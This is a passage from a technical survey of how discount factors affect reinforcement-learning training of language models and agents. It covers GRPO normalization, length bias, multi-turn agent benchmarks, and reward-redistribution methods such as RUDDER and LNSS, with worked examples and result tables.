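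The gains of about ten points on AMC 2023 are harder to interpret. All four AMC scores are multiples of half a point, which fits a test of 40 problems taken five times, so ten points would be four problems. The five runs do little to reduce the uncertainty from having so few problems, because the model always chose its most probable next token and would have given nearly the same answers each time. Both models lost a little accuracy on the Olympiad test.

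In a separate experiment, Ayoub and colleagues varied γ for a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, on GSM8K. Lower values reliably shortened the responses, but accuracy could fall if γ was too low.

### Extra attempts for the discounted model

A discounted model generates fewer tokens per attempt, so it processes fewer tokens than an undiscounted one over the same number of attempts. Where Ayoub and colleagues thought this mattered, they gave the discounted model more attempts or the undiscounted one fewer, so that both processed a similar number of tokens.

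This comparison fairly tests which method gives better results for the same amount of generated text, but extra attempts can improve accuracy on their own. With responses 37% shorter, as Phi-4's were on AMC 2023, the same token budget allows about 1.6 times as many attempts. Larger groups can help because a group of attempts that all fail gives GRPO no information about correctness. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains at least one success 57% of the time, and a group of twelve does 72% of the time.

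Some of the AMC gain may therefore come from more practice. The extra practice could also hide a small loss from discounting on tests where accuracy stayed level. An undiscounted run with as many attempts as the discounted one would separate the effect of discounting from that of practice, though it would take more compute. However, Ayoub and colleagues report that in some settings the discounted model matched the baseline with fewer samples, so extra attempts were not always necessary.

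### Dividing by the standard deviation cancels γ

When GRPO normalizes the scores in a group, dividing by the standard deviation can remove most of the effect of γ. Suppose the model makes four attempts at a problem, with 100, 110, 120 and 130 reasoning tokens, and the score is γ^K for a correct answer.

| Group | γ | 100 tokens | 110 tokens | 120 tokens | 130 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 0.99 | +1.39 | +0.40 | −0.49 | −1.30 |
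| All correct | 0.9999 | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Longest one wrong | 0.99 | +0.80 | +0.56 | +0.34 | −1.71 |
| Longest one wrong | 0.9999 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

When all four attempts are correct, the score gap between the shortest and longest is 0.095 at γ = 0.99 and 0.003 at γ = 0.9999. The standard deviation shrinks by about the same factor, so the advantages hardly change. When one attempt is wrong, the gap between right and wrong scores determines the standard deviation, so at γ = 0.9999 the three correct attempts get almost identical advantages.

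For γ near 1, γ^K is almost a straight line over the lengths in the group. The advantage in an all-correct group is then approximately

−(K − mean length) / (standard deviation of length),

which doesn't contain γ. Chang and colleagues derive the same result for a penalty of β per token and find that β cancels. Kassenaar and colleagues describe the effect for γ^K itself and call it the normalization-amplification problem. With only two attempts, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, normalization keeps nothing but the sign of the difference. If both are correct, the shorter one gets +1 and the longer one −1 for any γ between 0 and 1.

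The cancellation stops when γ is extremely close to 1, because implementations add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. If ε is 0.0001, the shortest of the four correct answers gets an advantage of about 1.2 at γ = 0.9999 but only 0.13 at γ = 0.999999. The strength of the preference for short answers then depends on ε.

All-correct groups can be common. *The Halt Vector* (2026) analyses a pool of 3,000 mostly easy problems, and the model solved 57% of them on all eight attempts. Those groups would have had no effect on training with γ = 1, but with any ordinary γ below 1 they push the model towards shorter answers at full strength.

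### A tiebreaker that can outweigh accuracy

This weakens the argument that a γ close to 1 only breaks ties. In the theory behind Blackwell optimality, length decides between policies with the same success probability, but in GRPO it decides between attempts that all happened to succeed, even if shorter attempts fail more often on average.

Suppose a model has two styles of reasoning. The brief one takes 100 tokens and is correct 90% of the time, and the careful one takes 130 tokens and is correct 95% of the time. The careful style has the higher expected discounted return when γ is above about 0.998. At γ = 0.9999, its expected return is 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the brief style.

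When GRPO compares four brief attempts with four careful ones, all eight succeed 53% of the time, and each brief attempt then gets an advantage of +1 and each careful attempt −1. In the other groups, the brief style's extra failures count against it, but not enough to offset this. Averaged over all groups, a brief attempt's advantage is about 0.93 higher than a careful one's, so training favours the less accurate style. Raising γ further doesn't help until ε starts to matter. With this even mix of styles, the brief one keeps the higher average advantage until its success rate falls to about 75%.

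Real attempts don't divide into two fixed lengths, and a penalty for changing the model too much can slow the shift. Changing γ also still affects mixed groups, which may be why lower values shortened responses in the experiment with Qwen3 1.7B. Chang and colleagues likewise found that their penalty coefficient mattered under GRPO, although it cancels in all-correct groups. Accuracy was 4.0% higher with β = 0.0002 than with 0.0005, while the reduction in length was 4.4% smaller.

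Ayoub and colleagues trained with GRPO, so their runs would have the same problem unless they turned off the division by the group's standard deviation. Their formatting reward could have weakened the effect in groups where some attempts broke the format. They also selected γ by checking accuracy on the training problems, which would have excluded a run where shorter reasoning had clearly reduced accuracy. Their results therefore support the whole procedure more than the claim that the discounted return itself protects accuracy.

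### Ways to restore the meaning of γ

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean and skip the division. The difference between the average advantages of the brief and careful styles then equals the difference between their expected discounted returns, so the careful style has the higher average advantage at γ = 0.9999. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), this makes updates noisier.

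Kassenaar and colleagues take this approach with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that begins each response by choosing one of three modes. The reward for a correct answer after L tokens is 1.3 × 0.99984^L in the briefest mode, 1.2 × 0.99994^L in the middle one and 1 in the longest. The briefest mode therefore gives the highest reward for correct answers of up to about 800 tokens, the middle one from there to about 3,000, and the longest one beyond that. Averaged over three training runs, mean response length on a 500-problem test fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

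Discounting was not the only cause of these savings. The two shorter modes also had hard token limits during training, and for the last 30 of the 90 training steps the researchers set every γ and every base reward to 1. They left out the division in their comparison runs as well, so the experiment doesn't measure how much harm the division would have done.

Another remedy is to discard groups in which every attempt is correct. DAPO, a relative of GRPO, trains only on groups with both correct and incorrect attempts, and Chang and colleagues chose it for this reason. In their tests, DAPO took 50 steps to reach the accuracy that GRPO reached in 250. But they attribute the faster training to another feature of DAPO, a gradual penalty for responses near the token limit. Discarding all-correct groups also removes the clearest cases where the model could safely write less.

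Even without the division, a correct answer can get a negative advantage if it is long enough. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) notes that this is hard to avoid when, say, 15 of 16 attempts are correct. If 14 of those correct attempts have equal length and γ = 0.9999, the fifteenth gets a negative advantage once it is about 690 tokens longer than the others. The update then makes a correct solution less likely, which is harmful if the problem sometimes needs the longer solution.

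*SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by setting the weight of the length penalty separately for each group, to the largest value that leaves every correct attempt with an advantage of at least zero. This weight is proportional to the share of wrong attempts, so it is zero when all are correct. The method also penalizes only correct answers that exceed an estimated best length for the problem. Together, these changes shortened responses by up to 52.6% and improved accuracy on AIME 2025 by up to 16.6% in relative terms.

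### Standardized lengths and decay after normalization

Kassenaar and colleagues distinguish Ayoub and colleagues' γ^K from two other ways of adding a discount to GRPO. *GRPO-LEAD* (Zhang and Zuo, 2025) also changes the score before normalization, but first standardizes each length within its group. Attempts of 100, 110, 120 and 130 tokens then get the same length scores as attempts of 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300, so hard problems, which usually need more tokens, don't get a weaker signal just because their answers are long. With γ^K, correct answers of 2,000 and 7,000 tokens score 0.82 and 0.50 at γ = 0.9999, so a harder problem with longer answers has a smaller gap between right and wrong unless dividing by the group's standard deviation restores it.

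Standardizing lengths does not solve the problem with all-correct groups. If a correct answer scores 1 minus a coefficient times its standardized length, GRPO's normalization still cancels the coefficient in these groups.

*GRPO-λ* (2025) applies its decay after normalization. It first gives each attempt an advantage by comparing correctness within the group, then reduces the size of the update for tokens further from the end. With a decay of 0.99, a token 100 places before the end gets about 37% of the last token's weight. This resembles the shortened policy-gradient formula, which also gives early decisions the least credit. The decay can't make a long correct answer's advantage negative, and an all-correct group still has no effect. The method therefore changes how credit is divided among tokens without directly rewarding short answers. In four comparisons with a decay of 0.99, its average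 accuracy over five mathematics tests ranged from 5 points below plain GRPO to 15 points above, depending on the setup and the version of the method.

### A length bias without any discount

GRPO can influence response length even at γ = 1, because the standard version divides each response's contribution to the update by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, each token gets a weight of −0.002 in a 500-token answer and −0.0005 in a 2,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less strongly per token. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones.

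*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that wrong answers were much longer than correct ones when a small Qwen3 model was trained with this averaging. Hard problems also tend to produce both long answers and wrong ones, so the averaging may not be the only cause. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token in the group has the same weight. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes methods that use no length scaling at all. These changes do not alter the checker's reward or γ.

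Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, measured how large the length bias can be in GSPO, a variant of GRPO that evaluates the probability of a whole response. They argue that the bias is modest in GRPO, where correct and incorrect attempts roughly balance. GSPO excludes more of the incorrect attempts, so the push towards short correct answers dominates. In one model that handles images and text, response length collapsed during training.

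Their correction multiplies each response's contribution by its length. For a 7-billion-parameter model, mean response length on validation problems was 3,940 tokens with the correction and 2,611 without it. For a 30-billion-parameter model, it was 11,014 tokens with the correction and 6,757 without it. The larger model's accuracy on AIME 2025 was 76.3% with the correction and 59.2% without it. Unlike in the experiments by Ayoub and colleagues, the shorter responses came with much lower accuracy.

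The uncorrected loss produced responses 34% and 39% shorter, about as large a difference as discounting produced in Phi-4. A comparison of discount factors therefore has to use the same loss in every run. Even then, an undiscounted baseline may produce long responses partly because its loss penalizes long failures only lightly. In that case, some of the shortening that appears to come from γ only removes length that the loss had added.

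## Experiments with language-model agents that act over many turns

In each turn, a language-model agent writes a response containing an action, such as a guess in a game or a command to an app, and the environment replies. If each turn counts as one step, an episode lasts tens of steps instead of the thousands it would last if each token counted as one, so designers can use much lower values of γ, such as 0.9 or 0.95. In one experiment, a discount of this size led a model to search efficiently, but in another it sharply lowered agents' success rates.

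### Guessing a number in fewer turns

In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) present a collection of training environments for language-model agents. In one experiment, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to find a hidden number between 1 and 50. After each guess, the model is told whether the number is higher or lower, so the best strategy is binary search, which halves the remaining range every time. They trained the model with REINFORCE, but normalized the discounted return from each turn onwards by subtracting the mean of all such returns in the batch and dividing by their standard deviation.

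Lowering γ reduced the number of turns towards log₂(50), or about 5.6, which Liu and colleagues treat as the optimum. (Perfect binary search does slightly better, with an average of 4.86 guesses and a maximum of 6.) In one of their example games, a model trained at γ = 0.9 guesses 25, 12, 18, 21 and 23, then correctly answers 22. A model trained at 0.999 uses all ten guesses without finding the number, and its tenth guess repeats an earlier one.

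Discounting is safe in this game because the fastest strategy is also completely reliable. Binary search finds one of the 50 numbers on the first guess, two more on the second, four more on the third and so on. No other strategy can cover more numbers in the same number of guesses, so binary search has the highest expected discounted return at every γ between 0 and 1. It also always wins within ten guesses. The theory of Ayoub and colleagues supports using a discount here, because success probability is the same for binary search and for slower strategies that also always win.

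At γ = 0.999, binary search still ranks first, with an expected return of 0.996 compared with 0.992 for a strategy that always needs nine guesses. At γ = 0.9, the two returns are 0.67 and 0.43. In a batch that also contains lost games with a return of 0, a model can learn much more easily from the difference at γ = 0.9 than from the one at γ = 0.999.

Liu and colleagues explain the failure at 0.999 by the lack of an incentive to finish early. That can explain slow wins but not a loss, because with ten guesses allowed, binary search earns a higher return than a strategy that sometimes runs out of guesses, even without discounting. The lower γ probably also made the better strategy easier to learn. The evidence is limited to one small model and one game. Liu and colleagues also list this game among those with rewards on individual turns, so γ may have discounted those rewards as well as the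 reward for final success.

A turn limit can have a similar effect without a discount. Liu and colleagues note that other researchers, who train with GRPO, tune the maximum number of turns to make their agents efficient. With a limit of six guesses, a player must start with a number from 19 to 32 to be certain of winning, because the other five guesses can cover at most 31 numbers. Maximizing success probability alone would then favour a strategy close to binary search. But the designer has to know in advance how many turns are enough, since an agent that needed a seventh guess to win would get no reward.

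### Crediting progress turn by turn

*ProCredit* tests discounting on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out requests by operating simulated apps. A typical request is to move a wake-up alarm to 06:00 and switch off two other alarms. An attempt succeeds only if the apps pass every automated check. The researchers trained Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 35 billion parameters on 90 tasks, with eight attempts per task and at most 50 turns per attempt.

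Their method, which we can call progress credit, runs the checks after every turn instead of only at the end. Progress is the share of checks that pass, and each turn earns a reward r of 0.5 times the change in progress. In the alarm task, completing one of the three items earns about 0.17. The return from turn t onwards is

G_t = γ^(T−t)R + r_t + γr_(t+1) + … + γ^(T−t)r_T,

where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The method normally uses γ = 1.

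Each turn's advantage has two parts. The first compares the whole attempt's score, which is success plus 0.5 times the final progress, with the scores of the other attempts at the same task, as in GRPO. The second is G_t minus the average return of all turns in all eight attempts. A turn that passes a check therefore gets more credit than the turn after it, and a failed attempt that completes two of the three items gets more credit than one that only reads the list of alarms.

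This matters most when all eight attempts fail, because plain GRPO then provides no learning signal. The attempts differed in progress in 55% of such groups at 4B and 39% at 9B. But adding final progress to GRPO's score at 4B completed only 65.4% of the test tasks, compared with 66.3% for plain GRPO and 71.5% for the full method. The gain apparently depends on crediting progress to the turn in which it occurred.

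### What an extra turn costs

*ProCredit* proves how much discounting lowers the return when an attempt becomes one turn longer. Inserting a turn that changes nothing after turn p delays every later reward by one turn. For any turn up to p, the rewards after p contribute some discounted value D to the return from that turn. The delay reduces this contribution to γD and leaves the value of the rewards up to p unchanged, so the return falls by (1−γ)D. This is 5% of D at γ = 0.95 and zero at γ = 1.

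In the alarm task, an agent might read the list, complete the three items and declare that it has finished, which takes five turns. At γ = 0.95, its return from the first turn is 1.27. If it reads the list twice before acting, that return falls to 1.20.

The proof covers only turns that change nothing, but a turn spent reading an app's documentation can prevent a mistake later. If we leave out progress rewards and treat length as fixed, an extra turn raises the expected discounted return only when it multiplies the success probability by more than 1/γ, which is 1.053 at γ = 0.95. A turn that raises the chance of success from 70% to 72% is useful to the designer but lowers this return. Ten extra turns raise it only if they multiply the success probability by more than about 1.67, such as from 50% to about 84%.

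To see how this worked in training, the researchers collected 119 groups at 4B, 189 at 9B and 148 at 35B in which all eight attempts succeeded. At γ = 0.95, the shortest attempt had the highest average turn-level credit in 94.1%, 94.2% and 91.9% of these groups. When the researchers recalculated the credit for the same attempts at γ = 1, the shares fell to 5.0%, 6.3% and 15.5%. Random choice among eight attempts would give 12.5%, so the discount explains why the shortest attempt had the highest credit so often.

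### Completion rates with and without a discount

The researchers also varied γ in the algorithm GiGPO (Group-in-Group Policy Optimization). According to the formula in *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), GiGPO assigns each turn the discounted return that followed it, then standardizes these returns among all turns that began in the same state.

Discounting is useful here because it penalises loops. Suppose an agent passes through the same room on turns 5 and 15 and succeeds on turn 20. At γ = 0.95, its returns from those turns are 0.46 and 0.77, so the later choice, which led directly to the goal, scores higher than the earlier one, which led back to the same room. At γ = 1 the returns are equal, and the agent can't learn from comparing these two visits that the loop was a mistake.

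On AppWorld, exact states rarely match, so the researchers grouped turns by which checks had passed. Within a group, one agent may already know how to use an app while another still has to look it up, and a discount favours the one that needs fewer further turns to finish.

The table gives the percentage of tasks completed on AppWorld's standard test set of 168 tasks, as the mean and standard deviation over three training runs. GiGPO and progress credit used the same progress rewards.

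| Method | γ | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 66.3 ± 1.3 | 72.8 ± 1.0 | 75.0 ± 0.6 |
| Progress credit | 0.95 | 68.5 ± 2.5 | 68.2 ± 5.7 | 65.1 ± 7.4 |
| Progress credit | 1 | 71.5 ± 0.5 | 78.2 ± 2.6 | 78.7 ± 0.9 |
| GiGPO | 0.95 | 64.5 ± 3.8 | 69.8 ± 2.2 | 57.0 ± 3.3 |
| GiGPO | 1 | 64.7 ± 5.1 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 74.4 ± 5.2 |

At 9B and 35B, the discount lowered performance by more than progress credit had raised it, so the discounted agents did worse than plain GRPO. GiGPO's default γ is 0.95, so a comparison at default settings would have made the algorithm look much worse than it is. At 35B, removing the discount raised GiGPO's completion rate by 17 points, almost to GRPO's level.

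The size of these effects is uncertain because each setting had only three runs, and the discounted runs of progress credit varied a lot. The 3-point difference at 4B is only about twice its standard error, and GiGPO shows no difference at that size. The evidence against γ = 0.95 is stronger for the two larger models, where both algorithms did clearly better without it.

GiGPO has done well on other tasks, including the text-based household tasks in ALFWorld. Using a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Zheng and colleagues report success rates of 90.2% for GiGPO and 72.8% for GRPO. These results don't isolate the effect of the discount, because GRPO also lacks GiGPO's comparison of individual turns. They do suggest that comparing turns can work very well where agents often return to the same states.

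### Hard tasks lose the most

The researchers sorted the test tasks into three difficulty levels by how often GRPO solved them. The next table gives mean turns per attempt and success rates for progress credit. In the last row, the discount applied only to groups in which every attempt succeeded.

| Model and γ | Easy: turns | Easy: success | Medium: turns | Medium: success | Hard: turns | Hard: success |
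|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, γ = 1 | 18.4 | 93.3% | 23.9 | 73.8% | 33.7 | 20.2% |
| 4B, γ = 0.95 | 15.5 | 92.6% | 20.2 | 69.0% | 29.3 | 17.9% |
| 9B, γ = 1 | 16.4 | 95.2% | 21.5 | 78.7% | 31.2 | 19.4% |
| 9B, γ = 0.95 | 14.0 | 88.6% | 18.0 | 64.8% | 24.1 | 9.8% |
| 9B, all-success groups only | 15.7 | 93.2% | 20.1 | 71.1% | 28.1 | 15.4% |

With discounting, the 4B model used three fewer turns on easy tasks and its success rate fell by less than one percentage point, so most of those turns were unnecessary. On hard tasks, the 9B model used seven fewer turns and succeeded half as often. *ProCredit* concludes that discounting removed steps that the harder tasks required.

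That is plausible, but the turn counts alone don't establish it. Between 80% and 90% of attempts at the hard tasks failed, so the averages mostly describe how long failed attempts lasted. A model that gives up sooner would also produce shorter attempts and fewer successes. Comparing the lengths of only the successful attempts would help distinguish the two explanations.

The drop in success on hard tasks also seems larger than the discount justifies. At γ = 0.95, halving the success rate is worthwhile only if the remaining successes are at least 13 turns shorter, but the 9B model's average attempt on these tasks became only 7 turns shorter. On easy tasks, its success rate fell so little that saving 1.4 turns would make up for it, and it saved 2.4. If successful attempts shortened by about as much as the average attempt, training at 0.95 raised the discounted return on easy tasks and lowered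 it on hard ones. An agent that perfectly maximized discounted return would have kept the longer approach for the hard tasks.

One possible reason is that the same network handles every task, so a habit of finishing quickly can carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. The last row of the table supports this. Hard tasks rarely produce eight successes out of eight, so the discount in that experiment acted mainly on tasks the model could already solve, yet success on hard tasks still fell from 19.4% to 15.4%.

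### Discounting only some groups

That row comes from a set of variants that apply the discount only in certain types of group. The variants help show whether the harm comes from choosing between successful attempts or from other comparisons.

| Discount of 0.95 applies to | 4B | 9B | 35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 71.5% | 78.2% | 78.7% |
| Groups where all attempts succeed | 71.7% | 73.6% | 74.3% |
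| All other groups, with no turn-level credit where all succeed | 69.8% | 68.9% | 71.5% |
| All groups | 68.5% | 68.2% | 65.1% |

Discounting only the all-success groups made no real difference at 4B but lowered performance by more than 4 points at each of the larger sizes. Discounting can mislead even in these groups, where every attempt reached the goal. As with brief and careful reasoning under GRPO, a quick approach can score higher than a slower one in these groups even if it fails more often overall.

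Extending the discount to the remaining groups lowered performance by a further 3.2, 5.4 and 9.2 points. In these groups, the discount can weaken the signal from a long successful attempt even when every other attempt at the task has failed.

The third row of the table is harder to interpret because it both changes the discount and removes turn-level credit from the all-success groups, and the researchers did not test that removal alone at γ = 1.

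### Two objectives in one update

The runs at γ = 0.95 combined discounted and undiscounted feedback, so they don't isolate the effect of discounted return. The part of the advantage that compares turns used discounted returns, while the part that compares whole attempts still used the undiscounted score. *ProCredit* acknowledges that the two parts have the same objective only when γ = 1. The undiscounted part should partly protect success probability, so a purely discounted signal might have done more damage. But the conflict between the two parts may itself have made training worse. GiGPO's results don't resolve this, because it also adds an undiscounted comparison of whole attempts.

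The progress rewards create another difference between the settings. Each reward is the change in progress, without the correction that potential-based shaping requires when γ is below 1. At γ = 0.95, an agent therefore keeps some credit for progress it later undoes. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

The experiment also compared only two values of γ. At 0.95, a success on the last of 50 turns keeps 8% of its value. Adalat and colleagues derived a bound from the time limit, and by that bound γ would have to be about 0.999 to keep the gap between discounted return and success probability below five percentage points. The experiment doesn't show whether such a mild discount would do harm. The turn-level part of progress credit doesn't divide by a standard deviation, so its preference for short attempts would weaken as γ approached 1.

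### Can GRPO use a discount at all?

*ProCredit* also cites *GEM* for the claim that γ below 1 is incompatible with group-based training over many turns. Liu and colleagues use this claim as an argument against GRPO, not against discounting.

Liu and colleagues point out that researchers usually apply GRPO to agents by treating the whole interaction as a single action with a single score. A single action has no later steps to discount, so γ is in effect 1. To compare individual turns in the same way, GRPO would need several continuations from every turn, including the turns within each continuation, so the number of continuations would grow exponentially. They therefore use REINFORCE, which can calculate a discounted return from each turn onwards without extra attempts.

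In *SeeUPO*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) give a more formal version of the problem. They analyse a simplified form of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation. It gives every action in an attempt the advantage R − R̄, where R is the attempt's total return and R̄ is the group mean.

The first result is that the simplified GRPO works at γ = 1, although most of the individual advantages are wrong. For example, an agent might succeed 20% of the time from the start but 90% of the time from the state it has now reached. If it then succeeds, its next action should get an advantage of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, but the simplified GRPO with a large group gives it 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. This error of 0.7 is the same for every action available in that state. Because the probabilities of those actions must add up to 1, they can't all become more likely, so the error averages out and the update still points,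 on average, in the direction that raises total return.

With a discounted objective, the error no longer averages out. The correct update would use the discounted return G_t in place of R. The difference R − G_t has two parts. One consists of rewards that arrived before turn t, which the current action can't influence, so it averages out as before. The other contains (1−γ^k)r for every reward r that arrives k turns later. These rewards do depend on the current action, so the update is biased. With a single final reward, a success gets a weight of 1 where the discounted formula would give γ^(T−t). (The formula that Hu and colleagues use as the standard itself leaves out the extra γ^t factor, as most implementations do.)

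This proof assumes that GRPO scores attempts by their total return. It shows that an algorithm that never receives a discounted score does not, in general, follow the gradient of discounted return. But the score itself can be discounted. If a success on turn T scores γ^(T−1) and a failure scores 0, the average score is exactly the expected discounted return J(γ). The first result of Hu and colleagues then applies to the new score, because the argument holds whether the final payoff is 1 or γ^(T−1). Ayoub and colleagues discounted the score in the same way, using reasoning tokens instead of turns.

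For example, if two of four attempts succeed, one in 6 turns and the other in 10, the scores at γ = 0.9 are 0.59, 0.39, 0 and 0. After subtracting the mean, the advantages are +0.35 and +0.14 for the successes and −0.24 for each failure. Without a discount, they would be +0.5 for each success and −0.5 for each failure. GRPO can therefore reward speed when it compares whole attempts.

In this form, the discounted return can't give the turns of one attempt different amounts of credit. GiGPO and progress credit can do this because they compare returns from individual turns as well as whole attempts. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which brings back the problem from the reasoning experiments. In a group where every attempt succeeds, γ = 0.999 would penalize extra turns almost as strongly as γ = 0.95.

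### Which turns disappear

The guessing game and AppWorld differ mainly in what an agent loses by taking fewer turns. A player who switches to binary search makes fewer repeated or uninformative guesses and becomes more likely to win within the limit. An AppWorld agent can also waste turns, and the 4B results on easy tasks suggest that it often does. But some of its turns find information or correct mistakes, and discounting reduces the return by the same factor for these turns as for wasted ones.

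Task length makes the conflict worse, because the lower γ was the milder discount relative to the length of its task. At γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 turns and binary search takes about 5, so an average win keeps 67% of its value. At γ = 0.95, the horizon is 20 turns, and a 30-turn success on AppWorld keeps only 23%.

The number of turns a task needs also depends on how much the agent can do in each one. Hu and colleagues stop every attempt on AppWorld after 10 turns, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained with their algorithm still averaged a task-completion score of 51%. The agents in *ProCredit* averaged 14 to 34 turns, depending on task difficulty. The models and set-ups differ too much to compare success rates directly, but some agents can apparently fit the same work into far fewer turns. A per-turn discount rewards this even if it saves no time or computing power. The agent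 in the guessing game cannot do this, because each turn allows only one guess.

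## Learned components trained on episode return

Researchers can also use episode return to train a component other than the acting policy. If the return favors speed, the component picks up that preference and passes it on to every policy that learns with it. This can be hard to notice because the finished component may be a network with no γ setting.

### Distance and doubt in one number

When success is the only reward, a critic trained to predict the discounted return that follows each state learns an average that depends on both the chance of success and how long success takes.

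At γ = 0.99, a value of 0.37 can mean certain success 100 steps away, a 37% chance of success on the next step, or a 60% chance of success in 50 steps, as with policy B at the start of its episode. More training can't separate these cases, because 0.37 is the correct prediction for all of them.

This does no extra harm while the critic only helps to train a policy on the same discounted return, since that objective doesn't distinguish the cases either. It becomes a problem when someone reads the value as a probability of success. For example, a robot that calls for help whenever its value drops below 0.5 will call 100 steps before a certain success, but won't call one step before an attempt that fails 45% of the time.

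A designer may also be tempted to use a trained critic as a source of dense reward, giving the agent v(s′) − v(s) for each rise in predicted value. On the certain route, the agent then receives a total of 0.63 for the 99 routine steps to the cell beside the exit. In the state with a 37% chance, it receives the same 0.63 for a single action that makes success certain. Worse, an agent that switches from policy A's slow route to policy B's fast one receives about 0.15 for the switch, although its chance of success falls from 95% to 60%.

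The potential-based form, γv(s′) − v(s), gives no reward for the routine steps, because each one raises the value by a factor of 1/γ, which the discount cancels. It still gives about 0.15 for the switch from A to B. Another weakness of a reused critic is that its values reflect the policy that produced its data. If an agent following that policy kept getting lost in a corridor, the critic gives the corridor a low value even if it is the shortest way out, and the progress reward steers the new agent away from it.

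A second critic trained at γ = 1 would resolve the ambiguity, because it predicts the success probability. Dividing the discounted value by this probability gives the average discount over successful runs. A discounted value of 0.37 with a success probability of 1 indicates certain success about 100 steps away. If the probability is 0.6 instead, the ratio is 0.61, which corresponds to about 50 steps. When run lengths vary a lot, this method underestimates the distance, for the same reason that irregular episode lengths score higher. A critic at γ = 1 can also be harder to train, as seen in the robot control experiments.

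### Moving the final reward to the step that earned it

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) turns predictions of the total return into dense rewards. The agent first plays complete episodes. An LSTM, a network that reads a sequence item by item and carries a memory forward, learns to predict the episode's final return after every step. Each step's reward is then the change in that prediction. If picking up a key raises the predicted return from 0.3 to 0.8, that step earns 0.5. The algorithm adds any difference between the actual return and the sum of these rewards, either at the end or in equal shares over all steps. The policy trains on the new rewards and plays more episodes, and the cycle repeats.

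The new rewards in an episode add up to its original total return, so each policy's expected total return is unchanged and the best policy remains the same. With a perfect predictor, future rewards average zero at every point because the current prediction already accounts for them. The agent can then judge an action by its immediate reward.

This changes the effect of discounting. Suppose the first action commits the agent to policy A or policy B, and a perfect predictor of total return bases its prediction on that action. The first step then receives a reward of 0.95 under A and 0.60 under B, and later rewards average zero. A now has the higher return even if the policy trains at γ = 0.99, where the original reward favoured B. If the predictor had instead learned return discounted at 0.99, the first-step rewards would be 0.21 for A and 0.37 for B, and B would have the higher return.

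An imperfect predictor's errors are sure to cancel only at γ = 1. Suppose the predictor overestimates the return and assigns a reward of 0.9 to an early step in an episode that fails. The correction of −0.9 comes 150 steps later, and at γ = 0.99 it is discounted to −0.20, so the agent still receives a net discounted reward of 0.70 for a failed episode.

Arjona-Medina and colleagues kept γ at 1 in their tests. In one small task, the right opening moves give a reward of −50 immediately and +150 eighteen steps later, while any other opening gives +50 immediately. The right opening has a total return of 100, compared with 50 for the others, but its discounted return would be lower than theirs at any γ below about 0.978. They compared RUDDER with standard bootstrapping methods on this and three other small tasks, with 100 trials per setting. As the delay increased, the bootstrapping methods' learning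 time grew exponentially relative to RUDDER's.

They then added RUDDER to PPO and trained on 52 Atari games, with three random seeds each. PPO with RUDDER had a higher average score during training than plain PPO on 34 games and a lower one on 18. The table gives the best scores on four games that the researchers highlight for their long delays. Delay is the number of frames from the first relevant action to the reward.

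| Game | Delay (frames) | PPO | PPO with RUDDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 200 | 77 | 199 |
| Frostbite | 90 | 331 | 2,669 |
| Private Eye | 180 | 899 | 1,429 |
| Venture | 150 | 90 | 910 |

These are large gains, but the theory only partly explains them. The Atari version also used a special exploration strategy and a memory that favours episodes with surprising returns, and it kept the original critic alongside the one for the new rewards. Three seeds are few for games whose scores vary this much.

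RUDDER also can't help before the first success. If every recorded episode returns 0, the LSTM learns to predict 0 everywhere and assigns no reward. The RUDDER paper calls exploration "very critical" for this reason.

### Averaging the next hundred rewards

Zhong, Wu and Si (2023), in *A Long N-step Surrogate Stage Reward for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, get a denser signal without a predictor. Their method, LNSS, replaces the reward on step k with a weighted average of the next N rewards:

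r′ₖ = (1−γ)/(1−γ^N) · (rₖ + γrₖ₊₁ + … + γ^(N−1)rₖ₊N₋₁).

The fraction in front makes the weights add up to 1, so the new rewards stay on the original scale. While the agent acts, the algorithm holds the last N rewards in a temporary buffer, computes r′ₖ once the window is full, and stores it with the state and action from step k. An ordinary critic then trains on r′ₖ plus γ times its prediction for the next state. Zhong and colleagues normally use N = 100.

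Averaging reduces noise. If the rewards are independent and each has a variance of at most B, the variance of the average is at most ψB, where

ψ = (1−γ)/(1+γ) · (1+γ^N)/(1−γ^N).

At γ = 0.99, ψ is 0.20 for N = 5 and 0.011 for N = 100. Zhong and colleagues prove that ψ also multiplies their upper bound on the variance of the critic's estimates. For small N, ψ declines more like 1/N than exponentially, as they describe it, and it levels off at (1−γ)/(1+γ), which is 0.005 here.

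The independence assumption fails badly when the only reward comes at the end. Neighbouring windows then contain the same single success or failure, so they have nothing to average out. LNSS also changes which successes score highest. A reward on step T appears in the windows of up to N earlier steps. After the critic's own discounting, each of those windows contributes the same amount, so if the episode ends at the goal and missing rewards count as zero, a success on step T has a return of

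(1−γ)/(1−γ^N) · min(T, N) · γ^(T−1).

| Success on step | Discounted return, γ = 0.99 | With LNSS, N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.14 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| 150 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 300 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

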